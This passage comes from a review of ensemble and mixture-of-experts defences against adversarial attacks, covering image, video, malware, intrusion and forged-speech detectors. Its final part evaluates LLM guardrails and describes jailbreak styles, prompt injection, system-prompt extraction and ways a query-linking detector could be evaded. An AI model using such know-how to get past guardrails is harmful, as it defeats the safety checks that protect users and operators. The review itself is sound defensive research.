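On ImageNet-100, the loosest tolerance reduced accuracy under the joint attack from 38.18% to 15.67%, although it was the best setting under AutoAttack. It also gave the best $l_1$ and $l_2$ scores and slightly better clean accuracy. AutoAttack is not designed to steer images towards a weak expert, so it did not reveal most of the robustness lost through specialisation.

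The test also casts doubt on the union accuracies. If the joint attack used the same $l_\infty$ limit as AutoAttack and the scores are for the complete system, which seems likely, union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under the joint attack. Even at the strictest tolerance, it would be at most 38.2% on ImageNet-100 and 14.6% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 maximum is lower than the union accuracy of either single network, neither of which has a router to attack.

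The candidate restriction works by limiting how bad the worst expert can be, so a wrong routing decision does less harm. It also makes the experts more alike, and with a tolerance of zero, all four would normally start as the same network. That similarity fits the theory that fragility at a routing boundary comes from disagreement between experts, but it leaves less of the specialisation that was supposed to justify using a mixture. The restriction also covers only the three training norms, so an expert could satisfy it and still do very badly on fog, and the attacker could then steer foggy images to that expert.

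### Joint attacks on video mixtures

Wang and colleagues studied a mixture of four 3D ResNet-18 networks with a top-1 router, which labels human actions in video clips from the UCF-101 dataset. They did not assign experts to attack types, so an attacker has no obvious wrong specialist to target. Their attack relies on a guess that the expert the router ranks lowest for the clean clip is the most vulnerable.

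The researchers built up the attack in stages, which makes it possible to see how much each part contributes. The table shows the accuracy of an adversarially trained mixture at an $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| PGD on the whole system | 22.1% |
| Improved attack on the whole system | 15.1% |
| Improved attack that also tries to change the routing | 7.0% |
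| Improved attack that also steers towards the lowest-ranked expert | 5.0% |

The improved attack searches for changes that have a large effect on the output relative to their size, and it adjusts its step size for each frame. These refinements account for 7 of the 17 points between PGD and the final attack. Disrupting the routing accounts for another 8, and choosing the lowest-ranked expert for only 2. Guessing which expert is weakest therefore mattered much less than disrupting the routing.

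Their remedy repeats three steps in each pass through the training data. It first trains the router to give stable outputs on attacked clips. It then attacks the router to find the two experts that the attacked clips reach, and trains those experts adversarially. Finally, it trains the whole mixture. The results below come from a separate comparison at the same limit, so the figures for ordinary adversarial training differ slightly from those above.

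| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 49.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 6.2% |
| Mixture, AAT (an earlier video defence) | 49.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Mixture, three-step training | 54.3% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| Dense network, ordinary adversarial training | 54.5% | 24.8% | 23.3% | Not reported |

AAT looks better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD and AutoAttack, but it fails completely under the joint attack. When the mixture is trained with three-step training, the joint attack does only slightly more damage than PGD. It also beats the dense network under the standard attacks while using 62% less computation per clip, though the dense network was not trained with the improved adversarial training.

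The 34.0% is still a result against a known attack, because the remedy trains on the same kinds of router and whole-system attacks that the joint attack combines. The researchers did not design a new attack against the repaired mixture, though the history of specialists+1 is a good reason to do so.

*Robust CurveMoE* reduces the harm from misrouting by excluding weak experts before building the mixture, while three-step training does so by strengthening both the router and the experts that attacks expose. A builder could use both, but neither prepares the router for types of input it wasn't trained on.

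### Whether base learners fail together

Joint attacks are easiest when the members have similar weaknesses, and adversarial training may make weaknesses more similar. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. For their main test they built attacks on four small networks of each type and showed them to eight larger networks of each type. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet pictures, so lower figures mean more transfer:

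| Attack built on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks built on adversarially trained networks transferred better to both kinds of target, and best to other adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads networks to rely on similar features, which would make them vulnerable to the same attacks.

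However, the attacks used an $l_\infty$ limit of 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the video study) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that noise this strong can lower accuracy just by damaging the image. They prefer a limit of 4/255 and count only images that every system labels correctly before the attack.

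Under these stricter conditions, PGD attacks on one adversarially trained classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks on the same four classifiers succeeded between 14% and 42% of the time, so transferred attacks succeeded at roughly a tenth to a third of the direct rate. The direction of the 2025 finding held in a comparison of two ResNet-50 networks. Attacks built on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% the other way round. Both rates are low, so the large accuracy drops at 16/255 are a poor guide to how often robust classifiers fail together under smaller changes.

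The shared weakness was much more serious among purifiers, which try to remove adversarial noise before an image reaches the classifier. One test used attacks built through a purifier based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. The targets were eight other purifiers and the classifier with no purifier. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a range of 58% to 96%. Ordinary PGD attacks, built without accounting for the purifiers, succeeded 25.7% of the time.

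All of these systems used the same undefended classifier, which makes attacks transfer more easily than they would between independent base learners. The shared classifier does not fully explain the transfer, since attacks built through a simple averaging filter succeeded only 7% of the time against DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers. Still, switching randomly among such purifiers would add little protection, because one attack could work against most of them.

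The low transfer between adversarially trained classifiers is more encouraging for ensembles, but is not evidence that a joint attack would fail. The DVERGE networks also resisted attacks built on each other, but ARC still reduced the accuracy of their random ensemble to 14.9%. To find out how often members fail together, a tester has to search for one change that fools several of them at once.

Both transfer studies also compared defences of the same kind. Neither measured transfer between networks trained on different attack types, such as $l_1$ noise and fog, so they do not show how often such networks would fail on the same image.

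## Detectors of malware, network intrusion and forged speech

Detectors of malware, intrusions and forged speech constantly face new attacks, because criminals keep writing new malware and each new speech generator leaves different traces in its audio. These detectors need to recognise attack families absent from their training data and, separately, to resist evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to get it past the detector. A new computer worm tests recognition of new families, even if its author knows nothing about the detector, while an old worm padded with harmless code until the detector's score drops tests resistance to evasion. Most studies of combined detectors test only one of these abilities, and some test neither.

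### Attacks that have to keep working

An attacker can change any pixel of an image and still have an image, but a program with a few random bytes changed will probably crash. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, set out what this means for malware. The detector $f$ converts a file $z$ into a list of features $\phi(z)$, such as the functions that an app calls, and classifies the list. The attacker needs a changed file $z'$ with

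$$z' = z \oplus \delta, \qquad \delta \in \mathcal{M}_z, \qquad f(\phi(z')) = \text{harmless},$$

where $\mathcal{M}_z$ contains only changes $\delta$ that leave the malicious behaviour intact, such as renaming variables or inserting junk code.

Gradient attacks such as PGD change the feature list instead of the file. The attacker then has to build a file that produces the new list, which may not exist. If an app makes money by sending premium text messages, the attacker cannot remove the text-messaging feature without disabling the scam. Network traffic has similar limits. A record of ten packets cannot contain only three bytes, and a flood of requests must stay large enough to overwhelm its target.

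Speech is closer to images because an attacker can add faint noise anywhere in a recording, but the result must still sound like the victim. The attack in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) alters synthetic speech so that it fools the forgery detector and a separate system still accepts the voice as the victim's.

### A meta-learner on top of anomaly detectors

A meta-learner cannot learn how its base learners score an attack that is missing from its training data. Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021), in *Prepare for Trouble and Make it Double!*, reduce this problem for network intrusions by using 14 unsupervised anomaly detectors as base learners. These detectors do not need labelled attacks, because they model the bulk of the traffic and flag whatever deviates from it. A new attack may have unfamiliar traffic values but still get anomaly scores like those of known attacks,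 and the meta-learner can recognise that pattern.

Each detector passes on a numerical score and a yes-or-no decision. The meta-learner also receives the number of detectors that raised an alarm and a weighted count,

$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1 + s_i r_i}{2},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if detector $i$ raises an alarm and −1 if it does not, and $r_i$ is its measured reliability, from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). With two detectors of reliability 0.8 and 0.2, the count is 0.75 if both raise an alarm, 0.65 if only the better one does, 0.35 if only the weaker one does and 0.25 if neither does.

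This gives 30 numbers per traffic record. The meta-learner is an ordinary supervised classifier, and random forests (collections of decision trees) did best on average. Zoppi and Ceccarelli tried it with the 30 numbers alone and with the original traffic features added. They then removed one category of attack at a time from the training data of seven public datasets, which gave 33 tests. The table shows the share of held-out attacks that each system detected, for six of the tests and on average:

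| Held-out attack | Supervised classifier | Stack, anomaly scores only | Stack, scores and traffic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port scans (CIDDS-001) | 6% | 66% | 67% |
| Scans (UGR16) | 38% | 79% | 70% |
| Fuzzing, or sending malformed data (UNSW-NB15) | 20% | 56% | 27% |
| Distributed denial of service (ISCX12) | 0% | 23% | 32% |
| Spam (UGR16) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Worms (UNSW-NB15) | 99% | 100% | 100% |
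| Average of all 33 tests | 48% | 63% | 61% |

Stacking therefore raised average detection of new attacks by 13 to 15 percentage points, but the results varied very widely between attack types. The supervised classifier detected worms well without stacking, probably because they resembled other attacks in its training data. None of the systems detected any spam, which may look too much like normal traffic to count as an anomaly.

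Across all the tests, including those with no held-out attack, adding the traffic features cut the share of records the stack misclassified from 4.1% to 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for the supervised classifier. But the extra features slightly reduced the stack's average detection of new attacks, and halved it for fuzzing. They may have led the meta-learner to rely on details specific to the known attacks.

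Zoppi and Ceccarelli do not report how many held-out attacks the anomaly detectors caught by themselves, on the grounds that these detectors do not distinguish known attacks from unknown ones. That would still be the most useful comparison, because without it we cannot tell whether the meta-learner improved on its base learners or lost some of their ability to spot new attacks. Stacking did improve overall accuracy, since the anomaly detectors alone misclassified 8.6% of records.

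The averages are also approximate, because they use the best-scoring algorithm for each test and some of the figures contradict each other. For example, the systems supposedly missed all the denial-of-service attacks held out from one dataset, although these attacks made up 17.7% of the test data and the systems misclassified only about 1% of it.

The newer *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) trains its anomaly detectors on harmless traffic only and combines them by a weighted vote. A supervised stage then learns from the vote's detections instead of labelled attacks. The abstract reports F1-scores (which combine precision and recall) above 98% on two of the datasets that Zoppi and Ceccarelli used, with far fewer false alarms than an earlier version. Like the stacking experiments, these tests measure how well the system recognises unknown attacks, not how well it resists an intruder who shapes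 traffic to look normal.

### Altered traffic records

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested evasion by using eight methods, including FGSM and PGD, to alter records of malicious traffic until one neural network misclassified them, then running 14 other detectors on the altered records. The methods changed each record's numerical features without checking that real packets could produce them, so the results measure the detectors' sensitivity to altered features and may overstate what a real intruder could do.

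Three ensembles combined the nine detectors that did best on unaltered traffic. Attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.60 against majority ("hard") voting, 0.55 against averaged probabilities ("soft" voting) and 0.52 against a meta-learner. Yet the ensembles' balanced accuracy averaged 0.87, below that of two single models, LightGBM (decision trees built one after another) at 0.91 and a small neural network at 0.89.

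These results are compatible because the two measures cover different records. The attack success rate counts only altered attacks. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of normal records that the detector labels correctly and the share of all attacks, altered or not, that it catches. Suppose the meta-learner is right about 99% of normal records and 97% of unaltered attacks, which is typical of its base learners:

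| Type of record | Number in the test | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,036,823 | 99% (assumed) |
| Unaltered attack | 230,879 | 97% (assumed) |
| Altered attack | 205,224 | 48% |

The meta-learner then catches 74% of all attacks and has a balanced accuracy of about 0.86, although more than half of the altered attacks get through. Its attack success rate of 0.52 was the lowest of the three ensembles, but the same arithmetic applied to the published scores of the single models gives lower rates, roughly 0.25 for LightGBM and 0.32 for the small neural network.

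LightGBM's advantage came partly from raising more alarms, since its scores imply that it flagged about 5% of normal records. But the small neural network flagged only about 2%, so a lower alarm threshold is only part of the explanation. Both models belonged to the ensembles, but the other seven members could outvote them, and one of those seven was the network that the attacks had targeted. Such shared weaknesses left the ensembles with almost no defence against the strongest attacks, which had success rates of up to 0.98 for PGD and 0.95 for FGSM.

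Alatawi then trained detectors on altered records as well, adding "adversarial" as a third label beside "normal" and "attack". This reduced the average attack success rate to 0.25 for single models and 0.03 for an ensemble of LightGBM models. The rate before this training was 0.41 according to the abstract and 0.56 according to the main text. The main text is probably right, because the detectors' average recall before and after the attacks implies a rate of about 0.56.

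Most of the improvement seems to come from the training, not from combining models. A single LightGBM model trained this way scored 0.95 on Alatawi's robustness index, and the ensemble scored 0.98. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines balanced accuracy, F1-score and attack success rate.

The ensemble was tested on the same eight attack methods used to train it, and these methods leave obvious traces. A second classifier identified the method behind an altered record with 97% accuracy, and was almost perfect on four of the eight. The ensemble may therefore have learned to recognise the traces of these particular methods, which would not help against a ninth. The study also did not include an attack built against the finished ensemble.

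### Malware

In early work on stacked malware detectors, Devine and Bastian (2019) tested stacks against poisoned training data in *Intelligent Systems Design for Malware Classification Under Adversarial Conditions*. They trained ten kinds of model to sort malware by type, using clean data, data with 20% of the features altered in each sample, and data with 20% of the labels replaced at random. All the test samples were clean, so the study did not measure how well the models handled adversarial inputs at test time.

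| System | Clean training data | Altered features | Altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each column | 92.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Stack of three strong models | 91.8% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Stack of all ten models | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

The best single model was a random forest in the first two columns and gradient boosting in the third. The full stack came close to or beat the best single model in every case, which is useful because a builder who does not know how an attacker has corrupted the data cannot know which model to choose. But random corruption is much easier to withstand than corruption chosen by an attacker. The experiment also does not test evasion or new families, because the test samples were unaltered and came from the same collection as the training data.

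Li and Li trained ensembles of neural networks to detect Android malware despite attempts at evasion. For each training sample, they ran several versions of PGD and trained on the most damaging result. They tested six detectors, including two of these ensembles, against 26 attacks. Many of the attacks were not used in training, including obfuscation, which disguises the code, and mimicry, which makes malware resemble harmless apps.

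Training on several attacks made the detectors much more robust than earlier methods did, but also led to more false alarms on harmless apps. Combining networks helped further if each was already fairly robust, but had unpredictable effects if the networks were vulnerable. Mimicry and a repeated mixture of the PGD attacks used in training still defeated every detector. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar weakness to mixed attacks on images.

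The mixture of experts by Jithin S. and colleagues predicts whether a Windows program is malware, which of 20 families it belongs to, and whether it is packed (compressed or encrypted to hide its contents). The researchers compared a version that has a separate gate for each task with two single-gate versions. To test robustness, they produced 1,392 altered malware samples using a mutation engine, a program that rewrites software without changing what it does.

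| Mixture | All three answers right, original programs | All three right, mutated malware | Mutated malware recognised as malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate per task | 96.7% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| One gate, identical experts | 94.7% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| One gate, different experts | 94.3% | 85.8% | 99.5% |

The paper reports attack success rates of 6.6% to 14.2% on the mutated malware, but it counts an error on any of the three tasks as a success, even if the system correctly flags a program as malware and only gets its family wrong. By the usual definition, which counts only malware that evades detection, the attack success rate was below 1% for all three versions, so separate gates mainly helped the system identify families correctly.

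These low rates are weak evidence that the detector resists evasion. The mutation engine did not use the detector's scores to guide its changes. According to the paper's dataset description, the training data for this test also contained 853 mutated samples, a number the researchers chose by comparing results on the same 1,392 samples they used for the final test.

In one test, they trained without mutated samples, using model versions that read only the first 1,024 bytes of each file. The share with all three answers right fell by only 1 to 2 percentage points, to between 93.1% and 94.9%. But those bytes are mostly the file header, which the mutations may have left largely unchanged.

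The researchers did not hold out any malware family, so the results do not show whether the mixtures recognise new ones. They also compared the mixtures only with each other, so a single network might have done as well.

### Forged speech

Researchers usually report a speech detector's *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the share of forgeries it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. This threshold depends on the test recordings, so the equal error rate describes how a detector would perform if its builder could set a good threshold for each new kind of forgery, which is not possible in practice.

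*Mixture of Low-Rank Adapter Experts in Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Laakkonen, Kukanov and Hautamäki, 2025) adds small trainable adjustments to the attention layers of Wav2Vec2, a large pre-trained speech network that stays frozen. Each adjustment is one expert, built like those in *RoME*. The best version has three experts and always uses all of them, so its gate only sets how much each one contributes.

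The researchers trained every system on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and forged speech. The table gives equal error rates on the test part of that collection and on five others:

| Test recordings | Whole network retrained | One adjustment | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone-style | 5.8% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 5.3% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
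| In-the-Wild (celebrities and politicians) | 14.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| FakeAVCeleb | 8.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 23.9% | 21.1% | 16.8% |

According to the abstract, the average on unfamiliar data improved from 8.55% to 6.08%, but both figures include the familiar 2019 recordings, and the first should be 9.55% based on the paper's table. Without those recordings, the average fell from 11.4% with full retraining to 9.7% with one adjustment and 7.2% with three experts.

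The mixture's advantage over a single adjustment is less certain than it appears. The three-expert version was the best of twelve mixtures, and the twelve averaged an error rate of 7.8% across all six collections, compared with 8.2% for the single adjustment in the table. When the researchers repeated training from five random starting points, the ranking on ASVspoof 5 reversed, with an average error rate of 18.8% for the mixture and 16.2% for the single adjustment.

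These collections differ in speakers, recording conditions and compression as well as in forgery methods, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar recording conditions. The paper does not report error rates by forgery method, or separately for known and unseen methods. ASVspoof 5 includes some adversarial attacks, but they did not target this detector, and their effect cannot be separated from the overall score.

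*Adaptive Mixture of Low-Rank Experts for Robust Audio Spoofing Detection* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes AMULET, a system with five "attack-specific" experts. All five trained on the same forgeries, but the recordings were modified afterwards in a different way for each expert, such as by adding noise or filtering out some frequencies, so the name is misleading. A shared expert trained on unmodified audio is always active, and a gate weights the outputs of the other five.

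| System | Average over six familiar or partly familiar conditions | New compression and transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Shared expert alone | 4.36% | 5.24% |
| Best single specialist | 0.93% | 1.21% |
| Average of all experts' outputs | 0.90% | 1.48% |
| AMULET | 0.46% | 1.10% |

Under familiar conditions, the gate halved the error rate relative to the best specialist. Under new compression and transmission, AMULET's lead was only 0.11 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement over the shared expert came from one specialist's training on filtered and reverberant audio. The gate helped more when the researchers applied several familiar distortions to the same recording. AMULET's average error rate was then 3.05%, compared with 5.05% for the best specialist and 4.56% for plain averaging.

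Chen and colleagues did not train a single adapter on all five distortions, so their results do not show whether specialists do better than a generalist. The last column covers the telephone-style recordings from ASVspoof 2021, on which the three-expert mixture of Laakkonen and colleagues had an error rate of 4.2%. One of Chen and colleagues' specialists, trained on distorted audio, had an error rate of 1.21%. Both systems build on Wav2Vec2 and were trained on the same forgeries, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the mixture, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

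In *Domain-Adaptive Dual-Gating Mixture of Experts for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models of nearly equal size. Their five experts only rescale and shift the speech network's features, and the experts and gate together add 0.17 million parameters to a network of 318 million. The gate selects two experts for each recording, using one branch that processes the raw sound wave and another that processes the speech network's features.

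The training data contained forgeries from six programs. On three collections of unfamiliar recordings, the mixture reduced the error rate from 3.7% to 2.5%, from 10.5% to 6.4% and from 7.5% to 4.4%. On two harder test sets from a 2023 competition, it reduced the rate from 27.7% to 23.9% and from 21.9% to 21.6%. Both reduced rates are still far too high for a dependable detector.

Removing the gate's sound-wave branch raised the mixture's error rate on the Fake-or-Real collection from 4.4% to 12.7%, compared with 7.5% for the ordinary network. A mixture whose gate uses the wrong information can therefore perform worse on unfamiliar forgeries than an ordinary network. The error rate on the same collection also varied erratically with the number of active experts, from 4.4% with two to 9.3% with three and 5.4% with four. Qin and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so some of these differences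 may be due to chance.

None of the three teams altered forged speech to fool its own finished detector, so their results do not cover evasion.

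## Detectors of malicious prompts

Companies that offer a language model to the public often put a small classifier, known as a guardrail, in front of it. The guardrail estimates the probability that each prompt is malicious and blocks the prompt if that probability is above a threshold. Some guardrails also check the model's answers. Retraining a guardrail takes much less compute than retraining the language model, so its owner can respond to new attacks more quickly.

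Hassan and colleagues divide malicious prompts into three kinds. A simple harmful prompt is an open request for something forbidden. In a jailbreak, the user disguises the request or tries to get the model to ignore its safety rules, for example through role play. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden inside a task that looks harmless. Researchers usually define a "new" attack by its style or by the dataset it comes from. A new dataset may contain familiar styles, so a good score on a new dataset is weaker evidence of generalisation than a good score on a new style.

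### An early mixture of simple classifiers

Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024), in *MoJE*, built a mixture with one expert per jailbreak dataset. Each expert counts the words and punctuation marks in a prompt and feeds the counts to logistic regression or boosted decision trees, whichever did better in validation. The researchers trained four experts, each on harmless prompts and a single jailbreak dataset, and combined their scores as follows:

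$$p(x) = \begin{cases} \max_j p_j(x) & \text{if } \max_j p_j(x) \ge 0.5, \\[2pt] \frac{1}{m}\sum_j p_j(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

MoJE has no trained gate. Averaging the scores never changes which prompts MoJE blocks, because if every score is below 0.5, so is their average. MoJE therefore blocks the same prompts as the plain maximum rule would.

The study also trained generalist versions of the same two kinds of classifier on all the datasets together. Specialisation made very little difference on test prompts from familiar datasets. MoJE caught 90.4% of jailbreaks, and 96.6% of its alarms were correct, compared with 88.0% and 97.1% for boosted trees trained on the pooled data. These rates imply that MoJE caught 13 more of about 533 jailbreaks and raised 3 more false alarms on nearly 12,000 harmless prompts.

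On three new datasets, MoJE caught 7% of the attacks in one and none in the other two. After the researchers added an expert for each dataset, it caught 94%, 60% and 47%. The false positive rate on the third dataset, which includes difficult harmless prompts, rose from 0% to 8.6%. The researchers did not run the pooled-data classifiers on these datasets, so they compared specialists with a generalist only on familiar attacks.

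### Nine specialists and a router

BAGEL, by Hassan and colleagues, uses small language models instead of word counts. Each of its nine specialists starts as a copy of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's 86-million-parameter detector, and then trains on one dataset. The datasets range from 1,042 to 252,956 prompts.

These specialists are not divided by attack style. Six of the nine datasets contain jailbreaks, and two contain all three kinds of malicious prompt. Every specialist also starts from Prompt Guard 2, which Meta had already trained on jailbreaks and injections.

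BAGEL handles a prompt in four steps:

1. It draws $n$ specialists at random.
2. If the optional router is on, the router picks one specialist and random selection supplies the other $n-1$.
3. Each selected specialist scores the prompt, and BAGEL shifts the score to $p_j - \tau_j + 0.5$. Here $\tau_j$ is the threshold that worked best for specialist $j$ on calibration data from its own dataset.
4. BAGEL averages the shifted scores and compares the result with 0.5.

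The shift puts the specialists' scores on a common scale. For example, a score of 0.7 from a specialist with a threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.4, which counts towards "harmless". A score of 0.4 from a specialist with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.6, which counts towards "malicious".

The router is DistilBERT, a text classifier with 66 million parameters, trained to predict which of the nine datasets a prompt came from. Predicting the dataset may not be the same as predicting which specialist will classify the prompt correctly.

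The test set has 4,243 malicious and 1,097 harmless prompts from five datasets that Hassan and colleagues did not use for training or calibration. Some of its content may still be familiar. Two of the five datasets collect prompts from many public sources, and the researchers expect some overlap with the training data. The table gives BAGEL's F1-scores:

| Specialists used per prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
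|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chosen at random | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.764 |
| One chosen by the router | 0.747 | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.764 |

The router helped most when BAGEL used only one or two specialists per prompt. With one specialist, it raised F1 from 0.710 to 0.747. This is one of the few direct tests of a router on data held out from every trained part, and the result is encouraging. But the router may have favoured one or two specialists that do well on most prompts. A good test of this would be to compare the router with always using the specialist that had the best calibration results. The study does not report each specialist's score or how often the router chose it.

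BAGEL reached an F1 of 0.772 with three specialists selected by routing and 0.764 with all nine. This difference of 0.008 may be due to chance, because each setting has only one published figure and F1 fell slightly when BAGEL used two random specialists instead of one.

The main results and appendices include no generalist trained on the pooled data, either at 86 million parameters or at the size of the ensemble. Some of the competing detectors were trained on the same data, but they differ too much in size and design to serve as a control.

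Bootstrap aggregation, the method BAGEL is named after, would have been another useful comparison. It trains every member on a random sample of the same pooled data, so no member specialises in one dataset. Without baselines like these, BAGEL does not meet the standard for a fair comparison, and its scores do not show whether training each member on one dataset helped.

### Why F1 is misleading here

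F1 can be written in terms of true positives (attacks caught), false positives (harmless prompts flagged) and false negatives (attacks missed):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

In the BAGEL test set, 79% of the prompts are malicious. A detector that flagged every prompt would have 4,243 true positives, 1,097 false positives and no false negatives, for an F1 of 0.886. This is higher than any real detector scored in the study:

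| Detector | Attack success rate | False positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five random specialists | 34.2% | 30.7% | 0.757 | 0.675 |
| BAGEL, three specialists with routing | 32.5% | 28.8% | 0.772 | 0.694 |
| StruQ (7 billion parameters) | 6.5% | 73.2% | 0.880 | 0.602 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | 43.1% | 6.8% | 0.717 | 0.751 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0.886 | 0.500 |

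StruQ, a defence against prompt injection that the researchers adapted into a detector, has the best F1 of the real systems because it flags most prompts, both malicious and harmless. Google's ShieldGemma leads on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of prompt.

The ranking by F1 also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are malicious and the error rates stay the same. BAGEL with routing would catch about 68 attacks and raise about 2,850 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.04. ShieldGemma would catch 57 and raise about 670 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.14.

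Hassan and colleagues point out that at least 19% of the harmless test prompts are designed to imitate jailbreaks, so BAGEL should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. They also note that an operator could reduce false alarms by resetting the thresholds. That would let more attacks through, and they do not report how many BAGEL would miss at ShieldGemma's false positive rate.

The same problem affects the test on multi-turn conversations. BAGEL had never trained on such conversations, and with five random specialists it scored an F1 of 0.660. The published rates imply that slightly under half of the 2,400 conversations were malicious, so flagging every conversation would score about 0.65. BAGEL flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. When it checked each turn separately and raised an alarm if any turn looked malicious, that share rose to 89%.

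### Adding a specialist for a new dataset

BAGEL's developers can respond to a new attack by training one more small specialist and retraining the router. To test this, Hassan and colleagues added a specialist for WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. They trained the specialist on one part of the collection and tested BAGEL on another. With the router selecting one specialist for each prompt, F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.92.

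Only the 0.70 measures performance on an unfamiliar source, because the 0.92 came after exposure to the new dataset. The 0.92 is also hard to interpret. The test part has 2,000 malicious and 210 harmless prompts, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.95. The researchers report only F1 for this experiment, so the improvement could partly reflect a greater tendency to flag any prompt, harmless or malicious.

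The gain was smaller when BAGEL used more specialists per prompt, because the others diluted the new specialist's score. MoJE avoids dilution by taking the maximum score, but each new expert can then add its own false alarms.

### Single detectors on held-out attacks

In tests on new attacks, single detectors have ranged from almost perfect detection to accuracy of about a third. These tests differ so much in design that their scores are weak evidence of which detector is best.

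Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. They left out one jailbreak type at a time and tested the detector on it:

| Held-out type | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Claiming to be a superior model | 100% |
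| Claiming administrator privileges | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
| Appealing to ethics | 92% |

The detector caught 98.3% of jailbreaks when it trained on every type, so leaving one out made little difference. But the three types in the middle of the table all belong to one group, which the researchers call privilege escalation, so when they held out one of these, the detector still trained on the other two. Ethical appeals, which the researchers consider the most distinctive type, had the lowest score.

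Different types of jailbreak also share vocabulary. In a keyword analysis, Hawkins and colleagues found that jailbreaks often mention ethics, guidelines or the model's developer. A detector that relies on such words can catch a new type without recognising its strategy. Other classifiers, with accuracy a little above 80%, assigned many of the type labels, so some examples of a supposedly held-out type may have remained in the training data.

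Results were even better for a detector of attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a language model. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained it on three families of automated attack and tested it on a fourth, holding out each family in turn. Average recall on the held-out family was 99.98%, with no false positives.

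That test classified groups of related queries, not single prompts. The detector, AdvGuard, works in stages:

1. A classifier examines each prompt by itself and blocks obvious attempts.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier query in the session, if the two are similar enough.
3. When a linked group reaches 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether the total similarity within it is unusually high.
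4. If so, a neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether the group is an attack.

All four attack families generate many versions of a query while searching for one that works, so they may produce similar patterns of links even when their wording differs. The held-out family would then be much less new to the neural network than "held-out" suggests. When Nayan and colleagues used the first stage alone on attacks mixed into ordinary conversations, recall was 69%. The detector relies on that stage to stop attacks that succeed within a few queries.

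The researchers also tested AdvGuard in front of language models against two of the attacks, which revised their queries after refusals. These attacks recovered the exact system prompt 73% to 95% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with AdvGuard. This is a harder test than replaying old prompts, but neither attack used knowledge of the linking rule, for example by making consecutive queries less similar. The threat model also excludes an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts.

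### The guardrail that fell from 91.0% to 33.8%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten published guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

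By the study's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that approves nearly everything gets a much higher accuracy on the public set. The table below uses the published figures to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught. Its ranges cover every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
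|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

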